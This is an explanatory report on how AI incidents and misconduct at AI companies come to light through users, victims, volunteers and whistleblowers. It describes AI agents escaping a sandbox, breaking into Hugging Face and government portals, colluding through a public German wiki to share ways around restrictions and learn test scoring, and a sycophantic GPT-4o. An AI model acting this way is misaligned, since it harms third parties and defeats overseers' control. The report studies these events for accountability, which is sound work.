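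Other readers offer little protection against such articles. *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction* compared fake articles on Seeking Alpha with legitimate ones and found no evidence that commenters could tell them apart. The site's editors did only a little better. *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023) found that after the SEC revealed that companies had secretly paid for flattering articles on such sites, small investors traded less on all the articles there, including honest ones. For small companies, trading volume fell by 23.5 percent.

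Fake articles about companies seem to be most common when nobody can check them. *The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News* (Liu and Moss, 2022) classified 125,475 Seeking Alpha articles using software that looks for signs of deception in the wording. Articles classed as fake were most common on the day before a company announced its earnings and became much rarer straight afterwards, while those classed as honest peaked the day after. The software surely misjudges some articles, but its mistakes seem unlikely to explain this timing. Companies that published more forecasts and more readable annual reports also attracted fewer fakes. An AI company that wants fewer false accusations could therefore start by publishing more facts that outsiders can check.

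AI can now write the posts, too. In *Social Finance in the Age of AI*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran more than 130,000 articles and messages from 2022 to 2024 through a commercial detector of AI-written text. The estimated share rose from almost nothing to about 10 percent on Seeking Alpha in late 2023, and to 7 percent on r/WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum with little moderation, by the end of 2024.

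On Seeking Alpha, where editors screen each article, volatility was slightly lower after AI-written articles. On r/WallStreetBets, trading surged, and the odds of an extreme one-day price jump were 57 percent higher on days with AI-written posts. The researchers attribute the difference to how the sites are run and who uses them. But r/WallStreetBets users also turned to AI when small investors were already buying heavily, so the AI posts may have been a response to the excitement as much as a cause of it.

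On both sites, the comments under AI-written posts disagreed with one another about 10 percent less than usual. That weakens one of the main advantages of a crowd: its members notice different things. The study did not measure whether AI makes false accusations more common, and its data end in 2024. Since then, AI-written text has become cheaper and harder to recognise.

### Three cases at AI companies

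On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon posted screenshots of its absurd praise. It congratulated one user on a proposal to sell excrement on a stick. It praised another, who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls, for speaking the truth "so clearly and powerfully" (Georgetown Law, *Tech Brief*, 2025).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded the problem on April 27. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap (Willison (2025)), and two days later it went back to an earlier version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI explained that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. It had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Because people often like flattery, these ratings helped cause the fault that users found.

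OpenAI's own checks had missed the model's flattery. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for flattery. Anthropic had already published one that anybody could use. OpenAI promised to add such tests and to let more users try updates before release. Georgetown Law noted that by the end of July, OpenAI had published no technical details of the fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

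This was a product fault. OpenAI's published rules for its models include "don't be sycophantic", but the company seems to have broken that rule through carelessness and did not hide the result. Users also don't reliably push for safety. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many complained that they missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

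**Llama 4.** Meta released two of its Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025, and announced that one of them, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta noted in the announcement that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version". Anyone could download the released model, and within about a day researchers noticed that it behaved differently from the leaderboard version, which wrote long answers full of emojis.

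Within three days, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed its rules and added the released version to its leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd. Meta replied that it experiments with many variants. Shivalika Singh and colleagues, some of whom worked for the rival developer Cohere, later reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch.

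Meta's claim was misleading, and it resulted from the company's choice of which model to submit, not from a product fault. But it is hard to name a law or public commitment that Meta broke, and the note disclosed part of the truth. An inflated ranking is also not a serious risk or harm. The case is therefore close to misconduct but does not clearly meet the definition.

An anonymous post on a Chinese website, circulating at the same time, made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test questions used to evaluate it. The post was supposedly by a Meta employee who had resigned in protest. Meta denied the accusation, and outsiders could not check it because they could not see the training data. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models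 for different tests. His account supported what online communities had already worked out about the leaderboard, but it did not confirm the accusation about training.

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. On December 20, OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had solved about 25 percent of them. Earlier models had solved about 2 percent. In a new version of its paper released the same day, Epoch AI thanked OpenAI for its support. This drew little attention until mid-January, when a contractor for Epoch AI pointed it out under a pseudonym on the online forum LessWrong. The contractor added that many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know about OpenAI's role.

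Epoch AI's partnership with OpenAI on the FrontierMath benchmark came under public scrutiny about ten weeks after the benchmark was announced and four weeks after the first public trace of the partnership. In the main reply, Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open and said that its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI then published who owned the problems and who could see them, and prepared a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

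OpenAI and Epoch AI had concealed a conflict of interest. This was a fault of conduct, not of a product, but it again falls short of misconduct as defined here unless OpenAI broke its promise about training. When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 percent. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the model, the computing power and the set of problems all differed from those used in December.

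### What a crowd can check for itself

The flattery and the leaderboard model each came to light within about two days, because anybody who doubted the first posts could repeat the comparison in minutes. The FrontierMath funding took much longer, because outsiders had no evidence of it until the acknowledgement appeared, and even then it took somebody who knew the contributors to see why it mattered.

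Reproducible evidence helps with several steps between a trace and a correction. Others can easily verify it, and a company can hardly deny something its customers can see on their own screens. In the GPT-4o case, the users also had leverage, since OpenAI needs them to keep using ChatGPT. An online community that suspects a company of shortening an internal safety test has none of these advantages.

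These cases show little sign of deterrence. A developer now has reason to expect that users will notice if it enters a special model in a public contest, so it may at least label the model more clearly. But OpenAI did not intend the flattery, and the prospect of exposure cannot deter a company from a mistake it doesn't know it is making. It can only give the company a reason to test more carefully.

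Evidence about a product can also disappear. The flattering version of GPT-4o ran only on OpenAI's computers, so after the company withdrew it, outsiders had only screenshots. By contrast, anyone can still download the released Llama 4 model and compare it again with the answers LMArena published.

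## How did the AI agent incidents of 2026 come to light?

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers or used public websites in ways their developers had not intended. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, for example by running programs and visiting websites. Because these agents acted on other people's computers, they left records that their developers did not control, which gave outsiders a better chance than usual of learning what had gone wrong in the companies' internal tests.

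A company that learns of an AI agent incident and keeps quiet may be concealing a serious risk or harm, even if the agent's behaviour was not misconduct by the company. Keeping quiet may also be illegal in the European Union. It therefore matters when each company learned of an incident and whom it told, as well as who noticed first.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and kept them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have had no internet access. The agents escaped and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13.

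Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, five days before OpenAI's first statement. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring software had flagged the intrusion that week, and its staff then used an AI model to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose agents they were. Some commentators nevertheless credit OpenAI with the disclosure. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally".

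The technical report that OpenAI published in August confirms this order. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 an alert notified OpenAI of unusual activity in its own network, which it did not yet connect with Hugging Face. The next day its staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and that it had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its role a day later.

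OpenAI's statement was true of the activity in its own network, but Hugging Face discovered the break-in. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI on its own, since it had the server's name.

OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 staff traced a security alert to agents in a hacking test, and the people on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5 staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software server. They repaired the server, and the tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the people who led the July 5 response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered.

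### What METR could check

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

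About 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had written in July that the agents broke in to get the solutions to their test, but METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how it was scored. Outsiders could not have worked this out from Hugging Face's records alone.

METR's report supports the dates of the attack but does not cover how OpenAI detected it, because OpenAI's own investigation was outside METR's remit. The order of events after July 13 therefore comes from the two companies' accounts, which agree.

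METR had far more access than most outsiders, but it could not demand that access. OpenAI chose the period METR examined, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although METR could say where it thought something important was missing. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

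David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, objected that groups like METR need to stay on good terms with the companies they investigate. "Their access is entirely at OpenAI's discretion," he told Fortune (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). METR partly concedes this, writing that its wish not to discourage other developers from inviting researchers in affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. It stands by its conclusions, and OpenAI did supply more data after METR pointed out gaps. But METR could examine only the incident OpenAI asked it to, while other OpenAI agents had been leaving messages on a public website since May.

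### The German wiki

DseWiki, a website for German-speaking programmers that anyone can edit, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On May 24, OpenAI's agents began posting links there. They were taking timed tests that involved web research, and they came to use the wiki as a message board for sharing answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

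A human moderator noticed the agents' posts within nine days, on June 2, and started deleting them as spam. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16 and stopped on June 22, apart from a short burst in early July. This timeline comes from *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). It contradicts the claim in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) that nobody noticed until late August. The moderator apparently did not realise what the posts were or tell anyone who would.

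Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader who now does AI research, found the edits in late August. After the Hugging Face attack, they had decided with Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen to look for traces of other agents on the open web.

The team began by working out where such traces were likely to be. Web browsers normally use one kind of request to read a page and another to change it, so a developer can let agents read the web but not write to it by blocking the second kind. But some old software also accepts changes through read requests. The team asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what types of software had this weakness. Its answers included early wikis and, when the team asked for examples, UseModWiki, which DseWiki appears to run on or derive from.

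Investigators found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki and used the wiki's edit history to reconstruct pages that its moderator had deleted. Other reports put the number of posts at 17,000 or 18,000, and the agents had signed them with about 3,700 different names.

The team had several reasons to think that the agents belonged to OpenAI. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link with the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The agents were working on the kind of technical questions that AI companies use to train and test models. Public server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud service Azure, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The logs also showed visits by people or organisations connected with OpenAI, and the agents' activity stopped abruptly afterwards.

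The visits by OpenAI employees are the strongest evidence of the company's involvement, since anyone can call an account "OpenAIResearcher" and Azure has many customers. An impostor using OpenAI's name might also have attracted curious employees to the wiki, but it would be a strange coincidence if the impostor stopped just after they arrived.

The team shared its findings with Reuters before publishing them on September 4. Reuters' own story, which also ran as CP24's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), cited two people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and had kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Four people said that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look into such activity more widely but had met resistance from colleagues, including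 legal advisers. The claim of concealment came from these insiders, since the wiki's edits and logs were evidence only of what the agents had done.

Reuters and the researchers refused to show OpenAI the report before publication, and the company told Reuters that it could not respond meaningfully without seeing it. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It also said that the wiki would not have belonged in a report on the Hugging Face attack because the two were unrelated. On September 5 it acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the incident and promised to publish within weeks a framework for reporting such behaviour. As Nolan noted, it did not say when it had learned of the incident.

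The logs suggest that somebody at OpenAI knew by June 22, more than two months before the story. Reuters' sources said only that officials had known for weeks. Both could be right if the people who knew in June did not tell officials right away. In the Hugging Face case, a team had also seen warning signs that did not reach the people in charge.

Other volunteers joined the search. Within hours of the researchers publishing their data, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to an AI agent and told it to look for the same names and phrases elsewhere. Six days after the first story, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that a group called Swarmchasers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high school chemistry class.

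Most of these finds consisted of a few posts, and many remained unconfirmed. Volunteers could read what the agents had written, but for most sites they could not tell which company had run the agents. At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

### Government websites in Australia and the United States

Volunteers did not help discover the next incident to become public. On June 18, an OpenAI agent got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

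In mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and tests because of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI discovered that its agent had got into an Australian Medicare portal in June. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian and others, describes what followed. On September 10, OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff read the email the next day, told Australia's cyber-intelligence agency on September 15 and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22.

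The government told the public about the intrusion on September 24, 14 weeks after it happened. OpenAI had taken about eight weeks to notice it and another four to report it, and the government took two more to announce it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI replied that it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agency a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

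A day or two later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also targeted US government websites during testing. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that they accessed data from the Census Bureau and the SEC and tried to hack a Department of Education website. Former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems, but it was OpenAI that disclosed these cases. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the company was conducting an "extensive and ongoing review" of its agents' use of the internet.

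### Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement in July prompted Anthropic to review its own records. It discovered that a contractor had mistakenly given a testing environment internet access, and that Anthropic's models had used this access months before to break into the systems of three other companies. The models took data from one of these companies and installed malware at another. Nobody detected the break-ins at the time, according to *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026). The paper also mentions a more recent failure that it says Meta chose to disclose, but it doesn't describe the failure, so the table leaves Meta out.

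| Incident | Who noticed first | Evidence | First public account | When the company spoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Hugging Face, within days | Its own security monitoring | Hugging Face, July 16 | July 21 |
| OpenAI agents on the German wiki, from May 24 | A moderator on June 2, who treated the posts as spam; researchers in late August | Public edits and server logs | The researchers and Reuters, September 4, about 15 weeks after the first posts | September 5 |
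| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal, June 18 | OpenAI, mid-August | Review of its own records | Australian government, September 24, 14 weeks after the event | To the agency on September 10 |
| OpenAI agents on US government websites, during testing | OpenAI | Review of its own records | OpenAI, late September | Late September |
| Anthropic models at three companies, months before disclosure | Anthropic | Review of its own records | Anthropic, July | July |

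### Does the public know only because companies chose to tell?

In an August 8 article arguing for the FRONTIER Act, Freedman and Hadfield wrote that the public knew of the hacking failures "only because the companies involved chose to tell us" and that no independent institution would otherwise have discovered them.

Anthropic's break-ins and the US government websites fit this claim well, and the Medicare portal mostly fits. The Australian government made the Medicare incident public, but it knew only because of OpenAI's email. Once the government knew, OpenAI could no longer decide what the public would learn or when.

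The claim fits the Hugging Face attack only if Hugging Face, the victim, counts as one of the companies involved. Hugging Face had good reason to warn its users. OpenAI chose to admit its role, but staying silent would have been risky because Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the police, hired forensic specialists, and found the name of an OpenAI server.

The German wiki incident, which came to light four weeks after the article appeared, contradicts the claim, because outsiders found the evidence even though OpenAI had not told the public. But it doesn't show that outsiders can be relied on to find such incidents. The posts had been on a public website for three months, half of them under names that pointed to OpenAI, before anyone recognised them, and the team that did was looking for exactly this kind of activity. Freedman and Hadfield's underlying complaint, that no independent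 institution has the job of finding these incidents, therefore still holds.

Outside volunteers could find evidence of the wiki incident because the wiki's edits and logs were public. The evidence of the other incidents was in the private records of the victims and the AI companies. Among the victims, Hugging Face had good monitoring and spotted its intruder within days, while Services Australia learned of its intruder from an email 12 weeks later.

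The Hugging Face attack also prompted OpenAI to review its earlier tests, Anthropic to check its records and Von Arx's team to search the web. Hugging Face's alertness may have helped expose all the other incidents, though perhaps not decisively, because OpenAI's July 19 alert came from its own monitoring. OpenAI might have found the attack without Hugging Face's post, but the public would then have depended on OpenAI to disclose it.

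### Why OpenAI disclosed more

OpenAI published much more about agent incidents in the autumn than in the summer. By October 16 it had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Legal duties, the company's own policy and outside pressure could each help explain the increase.

Legal disclosure requirements explain little of how the incidents came to light. No US law required OpenAI to disclose them, and Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that existing state transparency laws would not cover them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. On September 7 the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report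 from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. If OpenAI filed it late, it may have broken the law. Even a timely report would have informed the regulator rather than the public. It is also unclear whether the duty applied. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code of practice sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages is not obviously either.

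OpenAI disclosed some incidents without obvious outside prompting. On July 20, the day before it admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, it described a different model that had escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But it had no consistent rule. It said nothing publicly about the wiki, and it later argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said the company refused to answer.

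Outside pressure best fits the timing of OpenAI's disclosures. After OpenAI's short statement of July 21, AI executives demanded more details (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI promised a technical report, which it published in August. OpenAI acknowledged the wiki incident one day after the researchers and Reuters published their findings, and promised the reporting framework in the same statement. It emailed Services Australia five days later, although it had known about the Medicare portal for about four weeks. The timing of that email is weaker evidence, because OpenAI may only then have got far enough with its investigation to write.

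A company that expects outsiders to find an incident has good reason to disclose it first. Suppose disclosure would do 1 unit of harm to a company's reputation, and being caught hiding the incident would do 5. Silence then does less expected harm only if the chance of discovery is below 20 percent. The wiki report and the volunteers who kept finding more sites probably led OpenAI's managers to think discovery was more likely.

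OpenAI also disclosed cases that no outsider seemed close to finding, such as those on US government websites. Most likely, outside pressure led OpenAI to adopt a policy of publishing incidents, and it then disclosed these cases under that policy. If so, informal scrutiny exposed more incidents than the volunteers found on their own. But OpenAI decided which cases met its criteria, and outsiders cannot check the list for omissions.

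### Incidents that nobody noticed

These incidents cannot show what share of all such failures comes to light, because they include only the failures that did. Others may have gone unnoticed, for example because an agent entered the network of a small business that keeps poor records, or posted on a website that has since closed. A company may also have found an incident in its own files and not disclosed it.

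OpenAI's agents caused four of the five incidents in the table. This could mean that OpenAI had more failures than its rivals, that it searched its records more thoroughly, or that volunteers looked hardest for its agents. A developer that reported no incidents may have had none or may not have looked for them.

Researchers could estimate how many incidents remain unknown by comparing a company's list with the incidents outsiders find. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second. In a hypothetical example, a company lists 20 incidents, outsiders find 10, and 4 appear in both groups. The company's list then covers 40 percent of what outsiders found. If it covers the same share of all incidents, the total is 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50. The company and outsiders together have found 26 of these, so 24 are still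 unknown.

The estimate would probably be too low. It assumes that the two searches are independent, but conspicuous incidents are easier for both the company and the volunteers to find, which makes the overlap too large. Outsiders also cannot find incidents that touched only the company's own computers, such as the agents' attack on OpenAI's internal network in July. The company would have to name the affected websites so that researchers could match the two lists.

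## How much does scrutiny depend on insiders?

Anyone could read on the German wiki what OpenAI's agents had done, but Reuters could learn only from people inside the company that officials had known about it for weeks. Most of the larger stories in earlier sections also needed help from insiders at some point.

Insiders often help first by revealing that a document exists. Outsiders who tested Meta's chatbots could see that the bots flirted with children, but had no way of knowing that the company had written more than 200 pages of rules on such matters. A reporter who doesn't know about a document can't ask for it, and a company can answer a vague question without giving details.

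Insiders can also show what managers knew and intended. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company did something carelessly or deliberately. If a model turns out to have a dangerous ability that its system card doesn't mention, the developer may have missed it, or found it and concealed it. An email or a witness can establish which happened. Such evidence can also matter in court, because shareholders who sue for securities fraud must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

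Outsiders also need someone to explain technical evidence. For example, a log showing that a safety test ran for two days means little to a reader who doesn't know that the same test took ten days for the previous model. Theranos's former laboratory director explained such evidence to the Wall Street Journal, and a contractor who knew FrontierMath's authors saw why an acknowledgment thanking OpenAI mattered.

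### What changes when an insider comes forward

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) used government records of employees' allegations to compare US enforcement actions over false financial statements with and without whistleblowers. Where a whistleblower was involved, companies and their staff paid larger penalties, guilty executives went to prison for longer, and regulators opened proceedings sooner. An earlier draft estimated the differences at about $93 million in penalties for the company, more than $56 million in penalties for its employees, and 27 months in prison for executives.

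Some of this difference may come from which cases employees choose to report. They are probably more willing to take the risk when the fraud is large and the evidence is clear, and such cases would end in heavy penalties anyway. The researchers controlled for the severity of the violations as far as their data allowed, but employees see things about a fraud that no database records. Still, the investigators in these cases could demand documents and question witnesses under oath. If insiders helped even these investigators, they should help reporters and volunteers, who have neither power, much more.

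*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) examines how companies behave after employees accuse them of retaliation. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, employees who believe their company has punished them for reporting fraud can complain to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Wilde compared the companies named in these complaints with similar companies, before and after the complaints. The accused companies became less likely to misreport their accounts and less aggressive in avoiding tax, and the change lasted at least two years.

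This is some of the better evidence that insiders deter misconduct as well as expose it. But employees tend to complain when misconduct is at its worst, and an unusually bad year is often followed by a better one even if nobody intervenes. Using comparison companies corrects for this only if they were having equally bad years. An accused company may also have learned to hide its misreporting better.

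### The price of speaking

Retaliation is the main reason insiders stay silent, but its effect is hard to study because companies that retaliate differ from others in many ways. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses a natural experiment in which US states raised unemployment benefits at different times. Suppose a worker earns $1,000 a week and would need 20 weeks to find a new job. With benefits of $400 a week, dismissal costs the worker $12,000. If the state raises benefits to $500 a week, the cost falls to $10,000, even though nothing at the company has changed.

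After increases in unemployment benefits, employees filed more complaints with OSHA, so fairly small sums seem to determine whether some people report. The finding doesn't apply directly to AI researchers, because it concerns complaints to an agency, often by workers with modest wages. AI researchers would usually find another job quickly, but many hold company shares worth far more than any unemployment benefit.

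The chance that misconduct comes out also depends on how many people know about it. Suppose 200 employees know that a developer cut a safety test short, and each has a 1 percent chance of telling an outsider. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them speaks is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If only ten people know, it is about 10 percent. If fear of dismissal halves each person's chance of speaking, the chance that at least one speaks falls to 63 percent in the large group and 5 percent in the small one. Real colleagues influence each other, so these figures are only a guide. But they suggest that retaliation protects a secret best when few people know it, as is probably the case with the most sensitive decisions at an AI company.

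### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, left the company. *openai exodus* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes their departure as part of a longer series of exits by safety staff. Leike publicly accused OpenAI of giving his team far too few resources. Most of the others who had left said little or nothing about why.

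Vox reporter Kelsey Piper explained part of this silence on May 17 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI they had already earned as part of their pay, which for many was worth millions of dollars.

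A contract that forbids signers to mention it is hard to expose, because most of the people who know its terms best have signed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, had refused to sign, so he could confirm publicly what refusing had cost him. The equity he thought he was giving up was, by his estimate, at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. The New York Times later valued it at about $1.7 million.

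The day after the article, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the clause should not have been in any document, that he had not known about it, and that he was embarrassed.

Former employees then gave Piper the documents, and her second article, *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees*, appeared on May 22. In April 2023, Altman had signed the founding documents of the company that held employees' equity. They gave OpenAI wide power to cancel that equity or block its sale. Letters to departing staff required them to sign a release within 60 days to keep their equity. In some cases OpenAI gave people seven days to accept a long and complicated agreement, and resisted requests for more time to consult a lawyer.

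Altman's signature made his first explanation much harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he had read the clauses, since chief executives sign many papers that their lawyers prepare. No outsider could have found the signature in a public record. On May 23, OpenAI began telling former employees that it would not cancel their equity and was releasing them from the ban on criticism, unless the ban also bound OpenAI.

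OpenAI made the correction six days after the first article, whereas the first article on Theranos took ten months to report. OpenAI could fix the problem simply by sending letters. Its current employees also stood to gain, because they would eventually leave and wanted to keep their equity. Few safety problems have so many well-placed people who would benefit from a fix.

It is harder to say whether this was misconduct. OpenAI had made no public promise to let former staff criticise it. But the agreements may have broken an SEC rule that forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to keep people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, insiders said in July 2024 that the agreements appeared to make staff ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to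 prevent such reports.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and internal channels

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six of the thirteen withheld their names. The signatories argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them.

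They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, to support open criticism as long as it protected trade secrets, and not to punish employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The last request went furthest, because each employee would have to judge when the other channels had failed.

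Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the group accused OpenAI of recklessness but offered few details. As a result, outsiders could not check the accusation, and the letter exposed no particular act of misconduct. The signatories could answer that confidentiality agreements kept them from saying more.

Most insiders seem to prefer an internal channel if it works. According to *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 appeal by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, three-quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower rewards had first tried to solve the problem inside their company. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied more than a million internal reports by employees of US listed companies, using records from a large hotline provider. An increase of one standard deviation in a company's use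 of its internal reporting system was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 percent lower settlements over three years.

A large number of reports is therefore more likely to mean that staff trust the system than that the company is unusually corrupt. The study cannot show that hotlines prevented lawsuits, because well-run companies probably have both busier hotlines and fewer legal problems. Still, it suggests that outsiders should welcome a high count. AI companies may doubt that the public would see it that way, which gives them a reason not to publish the number.

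OpenAI published its reporting policy in October 2024, after the dispute over the exit agreements. Transformer found the policy general, with few specific guarantees. Reports go through OpenAI's legal team, which would also defend the company if the matter went to court. When the AI Whistleblower Initiative launched its campaign in summer 2025, the other five companies on its list had not published a policy, and none of the six had published how many reports they received or what came of them. Transformer reported in late 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish its policy.

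Some employees told the initiative that they did not know or trust their company's channel. One expected that using it would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. People who contact a campaign for whistleblowers may be unhappier than their colleagues, so these interviews don't show how common such distrust is. Lawyers for one AI company, which the initiative's founder Karl Koch would not name, sent a letter demanding that the campaign stop.

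### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around October 1, 2026. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Both studied whether people can monitor an AI model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Wang was a programme manager.

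OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face attack (Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In an October 9 public statement, it said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not say publicly what information was involved.

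The three gave their own account a day earlier, in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they never believed they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak writes that "talking to METR was my job" and says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR.

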